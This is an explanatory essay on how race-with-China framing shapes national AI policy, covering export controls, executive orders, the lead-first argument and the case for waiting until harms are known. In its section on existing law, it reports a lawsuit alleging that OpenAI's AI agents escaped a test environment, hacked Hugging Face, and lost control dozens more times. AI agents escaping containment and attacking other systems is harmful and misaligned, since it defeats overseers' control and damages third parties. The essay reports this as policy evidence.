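# Competitiveness framing in national AI policy and its consequences for safety

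## What competitiveness framing is and how it entered AI policy

Competitiveness framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) policy mainly as a contest with rival powers. Officials who use it judge a law, a subsidy or a test by its effect on their country's position. The main alternative is risk framing, which presents AI policy as the prevention of harm, so that officials judge a measure by the harm it prevents. The debate is mostly about the contest between the United States and China for the lead, which is the time, usually given in months, by which one country's best AI models are ahead of its rival's. Some people who use competitiveness framing also make the lead-first argument, which is that a country should secure its lead before it adopts safety rules that might slow it down. Safety rules are binding duties on AI developers to test, disclose, secure or withhold their models. The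 Biden administration used competitiveness framing without accepting the lead-first argument.

### What a frame does

The concept of framing comes from the study of political communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what the remedy should be. In his example, American journalists covering foreign news during the Cold War presented civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as aggressors, and commended support for the other side. He argued that omissions matter as much as inclusions, because most readers do not think of a missing remedy themselves.

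To show how strong the effect can be, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the first. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22 percent chose the first. Officials know more about their subject than these volunteers did about theirs, and Entman warned that a frame in a text need not influence its readers. Race language in a national strategy is therefore weak evidence on its own that the race changed the policy.

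Pre-release review shows why the choice of frame matters. In such a review, the government gets access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, to test it before the public can use it. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on these reviews. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which developers could volunteer a model, and the government and selected partners would look for security flaws so that they could be patched before release. *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the order arose from worry that systems such as Mythos, a then unreleased model from the American company Anthropic, could endanger national security and the economy. From that perspective, the weeks of testing are the purpose of the order. President Trump saw the order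 differently and called off the signing, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) quoted the remark when he signed a version of the order on 2 June.

Both readings are consistent with the facts. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour review, grant that a 90-day window is a real disadvantage in a fast race, since a company that takes part ships later than one that does not. Someone who measures the lead in months counts the 90 days as a three-month loss, while someone who counts unpatched flaws sees them as time to find some. An official who uses only one of these measures will overlook the effect that the other captures.

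### The contest enters policy, 2017–2022

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition", according to the translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners described China as responding to developed countries' strategies and admitted that it trailed those countries in high-end chips and basic theory.

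The same plan also includes safety provisions, which accounts of the race often omit. It directs officials to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" while developing it vigorously. It schedules the first AI laws and a capacity for security assessment for 2025, five years before the target date for world leadership. At least on paper, then, the plan frames AI as a competition without postponing safety work until the country leads.

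Foreign readers of China's AI plan mostly noticed its 2030 target. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treated his remark as typical of a growing "arms race" rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, says American fears of losing began with the Chinese plan. It cites an article in The Atlantic, sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen, that compared the moment to the space race.

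Competitiveness framing probably predates China's national AI plan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University searched more than seven million press articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: great-power competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common frame, appearing about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. But CSET saw foreign-policy discussion hardening between 2012 and 2015, before the plan existed. It also found that more than 95 percent of articles on AI companies used none of the four frames, and many of these were plain financial news.

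Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its defence act for fiscal 2019, and the commission delivered a 756-page final report on 1 March 2021 (The War Zone, *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*, 2021). The chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China a peer in many areas of AI, said that the United States must win, and described the contest as one of values too, pointing to Chinese surveillance.

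Based on that diagnosis, the chairs ask for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a new academy to train digital staff for government, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories and $40 billion for AI research. Their letter groups the urgent work under leadership, talent, hardware and investment. They also promise responsible military use and privacy-protecting standards, but duties on the companies that build the models had no obvious place in a letter about falling behind, and they are not among the urgent items.

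The next step was export controls, which here means limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued two rules that went well beyond earlier restrictions on single companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Exporters now needed licences to sell certain high-performance chips to China or to supply Chinese supercomputers. Licence applications to sell equipment to Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" if the factories made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past similar thresholds. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

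The department gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons, and one of its officials cited China's 2017 target of leading in AI by 2030. Officials were more direct at a briefing six days later, where, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), they tied the rules to the wish of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Competitiveness framing produced some of the strictest rules in the field, aimed at China's hardware, so it is not the same as a dislike of regulation.

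### The turn to risk in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two months after the chip rules, and officials began to take seriously artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Transformer lists three ideas that spread through Washington in this period: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The first two alarm people focused on accidents as well as those focused on China. People focused on China see a system that could permanently settle the balance of power as a prize, while people focused on accidents worry that nobody has learned to control it.

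President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, of which the first is that AI must be safe and secure. Its most concrete duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models", general models that could pose serious risks by helping non-experts make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control. Using the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, the order had the Commerce Department require these companies to report:

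- their training runs, current and planned, and how they secured them;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. These provisions required reporting, but developers did not need permission to release a model.

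Biden's executive order also kept the language of leadership. It stated that the speed of AI progress compelled the United States to lead, but it defined leadership as more than technological advances. Leading also meant pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad, including with competitors. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.

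Two days after the signing, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group, without China, met on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic recognised that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test them. Pre-release review thus entered international policy as a way to prevent harm, among governments that mostly considered one another allies.

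The full title of Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which the AI Now Institute cites in its history of the arms-race idea, includes both advancing American leadership and fostering safety. Three months later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

Countries that don't lead in AI also adopted the framing. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Russian policy treats AI as a strategic asset in international competition, and Brazilian policy treats it as a means to industrial competitiveness. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found a desire to catch up in every African strategy it examined, with risk generally treated as secondary. Nigeria, for example, hopes to build a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda hopes to become a continental hub.

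### Collingridge's dilemma

An older problem about timing underlies the dispute over frames. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) separates this dilemma into an early problem of knowledge and a late problem of power. Early on, a technology's effects are hard to see because few people use it and it is still developing. Later the effects are visible, but firms have invested in the technology and users have built habits around it, so both will resist change.

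Regulators have controlled some technologies successfully, which would be impossible if this were literally true. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines some forty years of experience and finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with air pollutants, and when designers could build in layers of precaution, as in civil aviation and, more contentiously, nuclear power. They did worse with new kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how society responds, and with capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. General-purpose AI fits the harder cases rather well, but it resembles the easier ones in that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. The 2023 reporting threshold made use of this by relying on computing power. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, but it allows early action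 because a developer knows how much a training run will take before anyone knows what the model can do.

Collingridge advised keeping a technology flexible and mistakes correctable, not that governments should always move early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) reads him as favouring active governance that adapts to new evidence. Chesterman (2023) argues that the question for emerging technologies is when to regulate rather than whether to. The dilemma doesn't specify when to act, and people can draw quite different conclusions from it. Schmidt and Work opened their letter with Henry Kissinger's version, that freedom to act is greatest when knowledge is least, and concluded that America should hurry to invest.

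### Two questions that the debate merges

"Lead first, rules later" sounds like one position. It contains two claims, and they can come apart.

One question is whether a country should secure its lead before it accepts safety rules that might slow it. The other is whether binding rules should wait until AI has done identifiable harm. An official could accept the lead-first argument and reject waiting for harm. For example, she might oppose mandatory testing until American models are eighteen months ahead of China's, then impose it immediately, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

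Some who reject the race framing also oppose precautionary controls. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that writes on internet policy, rejects the idea that two nations are racing, because the chips, data and users belong to one global market. It is equally dismissive of controls based on fears of catastrophe, and would let AI develop under market constraints while people watch its actual harms and benefits. This is close to waiting for harm before acting, though the reason is not to protect a national lead.

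Frazier and Rozenshtein hold another mix of these views. They accept that there is a race and that review is a disadvantage in it, but they think review is worth that disadvantage, and they prefer rules that people can contest now to rules written in panic after an attack. Proof that a lead lasts only a few months would undermine the imaginary official's plan but wouldn't affect the Internet Governance Project's position. A series of well-made laws passed after disasters would weaken Frazier and Rozenshtein's case but wouldn't help the official work out how far ahead she needs to be.

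## The case for securing the lead first

The official who would hold back mandatory testing until American models are eighteen months ahead needs a longer argument than "lead first, rules later". Politicians tend to give one or two parts of it at a time, in speeches and interviews. In full, it has five premises:

1. Rival states are contesting the most capable AI.
2. The winner gains a lasting advantage.
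3. The lead is small enough to lose.
4. Safety rules cause delay that could lose it.
5. The leader is best placed to handle the risks of AI, so rules can follow.

The first four claims give a government reason to hurry. Only the fifth connects hurrying with safety, and someone who accepted the others without it would have reason both to race and to fear the result. None of the five depends on AI being harmless. Some people who hold them also play down the dangers, but the argument is stronger if they don't, because it can then persuade people who take the dangers seriously.

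### The premises in their holders' words

Few leading American politicians of either party doubt that China is competing to build the most capable AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He pointed to China's aim of leading by 2030 and to its spending on AI in manufacturing and defence. At the same hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that seven of the committee's bills had stalled the year before, but said that she too was "all for winning". In a September 2025 op-ed, *Will AI’s Future be American?*, Cruz cited a newer Chinese plan to embed AI in 90 percent of the economy. That plan shows how widely China means to use AI, but it is weaker evidence that China is trying to build the most capable models, which is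 the premise of the case for securing the lead first.

Officials describe the stakes of the AI race in absolute terms. "The winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily," Cruz said in an interview after the hearing (quoted in Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

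Neither man explained there why the advantage would last, and supporters of the argument have at least two mechanisms in mind. In one, the country that first builds AGI uses it to speed up its own research and weapons programmes until nobody can catch up. In the other, a country builds its ministries, hospitals and networks on one supplier's technology and then finds it slow and expensive to replace. Cantwell had something like this in mind when she warned of "another Huawei", the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment American officials wanted to remove from networks that already depended on it. Cruz also expects the winner's values to spread with its products. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a record of his remarks at two conferences, he predicted that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool for global surveillance and control.

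AI developers have said that the lead is small. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that American models were the best in the world but that the country was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Two months earlier, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, had written that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing, in a letter accompanying the company's proposals for the White House's planned AI strategy. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he judged to be at best equal to several American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since put the lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months in an interview summarised by Moriarty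 (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The argument works only if there is a lead to protect and it is small enough for a short delay to threaten it. A rule that caused a three-month delay would use up half of a six-month lead, but it would hardly matter if the lead were several years.

Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a successor to the Bletchley summit, that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He also argued that restrictions protect established companies, and said that Europe's data protection law leaves small firms either paying endless legal costs or blocking European users altogether (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). The future of AI, he said, would be won by building power plants and chip factories,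 not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, reported his qualification that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

OpenAI's submission makes the point about delay more precisely, arguing that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so a new duty may slow only one of the competitors. Transformer quotes Sacks applying the same reasoning to President Biden's 2023 order, which he said "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer also describes an earlier version of the argument from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. To show how large the burden might become,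 OpenAI cited 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures early in 2025. Those were proposals, many of which would never pass, so the figure is a better measure of uncertainty than of what companies had to do.

Cruz told the hearing that in the 1990s Congress deregulated telecommunications and put a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, while Europe chose heavy regulation. The two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He also cited a European Commission report that only 6 percent of global funding for AI start-ups goes to firms in the European Union. This evidence is suggestive, but Cruz credits the growth gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and the two economies differ in many other ways. The comparison cannot show how much a particular rule costs, let alone what a testing requirement for frontier models would cost.

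The argument depends most on its fifth premise, that the leader is best placed to handle the risks, but this premise is the least explained. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Chinese and American scientists to an event in Washington to argue for cooperation on AI safety. Before the event, Bessent responded that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" (Responsible Statecraft). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to a Chinese account of the speech, Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he ranked it above public worries about safety and unemployment. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen making much the same claim in an essay against AI safety regulation. On this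 view, losing the contest is itself the harm that policy should prevent, and the difference between competitiveness framing and risk framing largely disappears.

Bessent's statement also shows that the premise is narrower than its wording suggests. Taken literally, the premise would make a Chinese lead as good for safety as an American one. Americans who hold it mean that their own country is the right leader, because it is a democracy or because they trust it more. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). A Chinese official could hold all five premises with the countries swapped, and would then have the same reason to hurry.

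President Trump made much of this argument in a few remarks on 13 September 2026, just after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but named none. He also asserted the fifth premise, that winning would help address the risks, but the report only paraphrases this remark and doesn't explain how winning would help.

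Trump combined the argument with a different one, that the dangers are not real. He attributed the warnings about AI to "negative forces" who were raising things that "won't happen", and three days earlier he had dismissed fears of human extinction (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If the dangers are imaginary, later rules would have little to prevent, and it hardly matters whether the lead or the rules come first. House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was closer to the five premises. He accepted that AI needs "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", provided that the country does not lose its edge over China (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)).

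### Why the order matters

The case for securing the lead before adopting safety rules depends on a claim about which mistakes a government can undo. A government that postpones a safety rule can adopt it next year, but one that loses the lead may never recover it if the winner's advantage lasts. A cautious person could therefore put the lead first even while thinking the rules are good. The same reasoning would favour early rules if unregulated AI could do permanent harm, and the five premises do not establish whether that harm or a lost lead would be harder to reverse.

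Supporters of this argument say that a country that falls behind loses, among other things, the ability to set standards. A government can regulate its own companies whatever their rank, but its rules have less effect worldwide if most people use another country's models. Vance told the Paris summit that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and that America would be the partner of choice for other countries. Cruz's op-ed similarly describes the prize as worldwide adoption of AI built around liberty, human dignity and the rule of law.

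The other argument for securing the lead first is that it gives the United States bargaining power. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He repeated the point in New York in June. By November he was describing a planned dialogue, in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

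China's willingness to talk fits Bessent's explanation, but Chinese officials may simply worry about the same dangers, so the talks alone don't show that the lead produced them. Bessent presents the lead as what makes agreed limits possible, whereas Trump cited it as a reason to hesitate over them. When he and President Xi agreed on the warning channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

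The promise that "rules can follow" also needs a date or a condition. The official with the eighteen-month target has one, so anybody can check whether she keeps her word. Trump gave no figure in Doonbeg. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reported that two weeks later, after a dinner with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, he was still arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. Unless someone states how large a lead is enough, a country that stays a few months ahead will always have a reason to delay the rules.

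### Winning by diffusion

People who accept the premises have built two quite different strategies on them. The first is diffusion, which means getting as much of the world as possible to use American AI. Sacks, its best-known advocate, measures victory by market share in the "technology stack", the chips, data centres, models and software that make AI work. He has said that if 80 percent of the world uses the American stack, "that's winning", and if 80 percent uses Chinese technology, that is losing. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes this definition.

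The strategy relies on customers finding it hard to switch suppliers. An American company sells chips or cloud services abroad, local developers write software for them, and each new program makes switching harder. Sales pay for the next generation of products, and a Chinese supplier that arrives later has to offer something much better or much cheaper. Speed matters at every step, so advocates want few rules at home. Cruz told his committee that American dominance depends on innovation and adoption, and that regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", must not choke either.

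His proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers and users request a two-year waiver of a federal rule that hinders them. In return, they would have to reduce risks to health and consumers and report unexpected incidents. Cruz argues that existing criminal, contract and consumer protection law already covers AI, and that waivers would produce evidence about which old rules to drop. The second argument concerns waiting for evidence rather than who leads. Cruz does not oppose every new rule. He and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. That duty falls on those who host harmful content and does little to slow the training of a frontier model.

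OpenAI's submission also asks the government to help America win the competition to spread AI around the world. It proposes sorting countries into three tiers. Countries that commit to democratic uses of AI would get the freest access to American technology, those that had let restricted chips leak to China would face stricter security conditions, and China and a few states aligned with it would get no access. At home, the company asks for a "purely voluntary" federal partnership to test models and share intelligence about threats. For companies that joined, federal law would override state rules on frontier model security (preemption), which OpenAI notes would take an act of Congress.

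### Winning by denial

The second strategy, denial, is to keep advanced chips from China so that American developers pull further ahead. The October 2022 chip controls were its first large application. Supporters of this strategy measure the lead by computing power rather than by customers, as in the diffusion strategy, on the theory that developers without enough computing power cannot train the most capable models.

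Two essays from 2024, both summarised and criticised by Transformer, made the case to a wide audience. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research institute RAND. A group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian countries could then either move towards liberal democracy and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and warned that free countries might not survive the contest. To beat China, he wanted the United States to build computing infrastructure and power supply on a trillion-dollar scale.

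Denying chips to rivals can improve safety by giving the leading developer more time. A developer whose nearest rival is two months behind can hardly stop to examine a model that behaves strangely. If export controls stretched the gap to two years, the same developer could spend six months on the problem and still be eighteen months ahead. This supports the fifth premise with a reason missing from Trump's remarks, that the leader handles the risks better because it has time to go slowly. But someone has to spend part of that time on safety work, and a chip ban doesn't require companies to do so.

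Advocates of both strategies have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would gain from the build-out he recommended. These interests are a reason to check the arguments closely, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

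### Where the strategies disagree

The clearest dispute is over selling chips to China. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Those who favor denying China the chips think each sale helps a rival train better models. Both effects can be real, so the disagreement is about which is larger and over how many years, since a ban hurts Chinese developers immediately while a domestic chip industry takes time to grow. The Trump administration has done some of each. According to Guancha, it kept strict controls on the most advanced chips but made a rare exception for one Nvidia product, the H200.

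People also disagree about exports to other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports by sorting countries into tiers. Cruz said it would have handed key markets to China, and he and Cantwell had jointly urged the administration not to adopt it. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and drop the limits on how much computing power each could buy.

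Much of this follows from a disagreement about AGI. If AGI is near, being first could be decisive, and slowing a rival by even a year could be worth the lost sales. If AI improves gradually and spreads like earlier technologies, market share matters more. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's language has since changed, and by November 2026 Bessent was preparing a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for the technology. An official who believes superintelligence is close has a harder time defending chip sales to China on the ground that market share decides the race.

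Advocates of diffusion are more consistent about domestic rules than advocates of denial, and want few of them. When AI executives asked for regulation in September 2026, Sacks replied that the companies could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Advocates of denial have no settled view. The Biden administration combined chip controls with reporting duties for developers, and Amodei, who wants tighter export controls, was among the executives asking for a slowdown. Denial is thus compatible with safety rules now, and some of its supporters do not argue for securing the lead first.

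The strategies also need different versions of the five premises:

| Premise | Winning by diffusion | Winning by denial |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are contesting the most capable AI | China must be competing for customers; it need not be pursuing AGI | China must be likely to build the most powerful systems if it gets the chips |
| The winner gains a lasting advantage | Users must find it hard to switch suppliers | Being first to AGI, or close to it, must be hard to reverse |
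| The lead is small enough to lose | Chinese products must be close to good enough to win buyers | The gap must be small now, and withholding chips must be able to widen it |
| Safety rules could lose the lead | Essential to the case for few rules at home | Needed only by those who would postpone rules until the gap is wider |
| The leader can best handle the risks | Selling the technology must bring influence over safety standards | The leader must use its extra time for safety |

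Some people combine the strategies. Kahl and Mitre want strict export controls and public finance to sell American AI in developing countries. They count five races between the United States and China, including races to use AI in the armed forces and in the wider economy. They think being first to AGI may not be decisive because frontier models are becoming easier to obtain, so the winner could be whoever uses them best. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid through limited cooperation, starting with sharing information on AI incidents. They want the United States to win the other four races, but they do not propose delaying work on safety until it has.

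## The case for waiting until harms are known

Some opponents of early AI rules would hold the same view if China had no AI industry. They think a government that regulates a technology before anyone has much experience with it will probably regulate the wrong thing, and that ordinary law can handle most harms in the meantime. The official with the eighteen-month target would drop her objection to mandatory testing once American models were far enough ahead, but John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, would presumably still object, because a longer lead wouldn't help anyone know what to test for. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he welcomed competition from China because it keeps Americans from holding the technology back to protect existing jobs and companies.

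Cochrane was responding to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. He thought it strange to steer a technology whose effects the signatories admitted they did not understand. He wants anyone proposing a rule to document a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. Until then, he said, "You have to wait and see." State legislators have not waited. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March, and objected that lawmakers had had little chance to study the market failures or the costs.

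### Why early rules miss

In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, gives the example of early motoring rules that required a man with a flag to walk in front of each car. Lawmakers knew that runaway horses and carriages hurt people, so they limited speed, although in her view an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car, and they were unprepared for faster traffic once he was gone. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock cite a law on home audio recording that Congress passed in 1992, most of which the personal computer made obsolete almost at once.

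Cochrane's favourite example is the aeroplane. In a 2024 essay that Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He argues that people fixed the dangers of looms, cars and aircraft as they appeared, and that there was always time to learn. The aeroplane suits his argument because an early crash killed only a few people and taught designers something. His example of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, suits it less well. He believes that a human-engineered virus caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and concludes that this research was "the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus is disputed, but if Cochrane is right, it took a pandemic to show that the research needed regulating.

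His other main worry is that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. A developer that has spent $100 billion on a model soon to be outdated has a strong reason to want fewer rivals, so he is suspicious when such companies ask for regulation. Howell expects that only wealthy firms will be able to afford compliance. ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* makes the same prediction about inconsistent state laws.

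This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, criticised a Texas bill that put duties on AI developers, distributors and users of any size. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, he quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who warned that companies would have to update their compliance documents after every substantial modification, which could be almost monthly for a frontier model. A small company would struggle to keep up. The 2023 reporting duty, by contrast, applied mainly to the largest training runs, so it affected very few small developers.

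Cochrane also fears censorship. A chatbot is a means of communication, and he predicts that officials with the power to approve one would first ask it who won the 2020 election or what happened in Tiananmen Square. This is a serious objection to letting a regulator judge a model's opinions, but a weaker one to testing whether the model can break into a computer network. However, a government that can block a release might do so for either reason.

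### The law that already applies

Existing laws would still apply to AI while legislators waited for evidence of harm. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recall powers and many discrimination cases. He cites the Justice Department's case against Meta over biased housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms. He wants legislators to close gaps in these laws, and he praises Massachusetts, whose attorney general simply announced that existing consumer protection law covers AI.

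Two lawsuits filed in 2026 support him, at least on whether old law can reach new technology. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other counts, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). California sued on 16 November over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the attorney general wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and order the company to change them. The state could bring this claim without a legislature having foreseen that AI agents would attack another company.

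The California case also shows the limits of relying on existing law. The state sued four months after the attack. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A reporting rule might have revealed the others before the investigation did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits or change how the company tests its models would hurt more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, a general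 rule would be fairer than suing one company.

### The option value of waiting

Rinehart's most original argument comes from finance. A company that can invest now or later holds a "real option", which is valuable because the company may learn more before it decides. He argues that regulators hold a similar option. If they pass a rule now, they give up the chance to pass a better one next year, or to find that they need none, so they should count that loss against the rule. The option value of waiting is what a government gains by delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more.

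Suppose that a rule costs 10 and would fully prevent a harm. There is a probability of 0.2 that the danger is real, and waiting one period will reveal whether it is. Acting now costs 10 either way. If the government waits, there is an 80 percent chance that it pays nothing. There is a 20 percent chance that society suffers a harm, H, and then also pays 10 for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

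0.2 × (H + 10)

Waiting costs less than acting now as long as H is below 40. If H is 20, waiting costs 6 on average, and the government should wait. If H is 200, waiting costs 42 on average, more than four times the cost of acting now.

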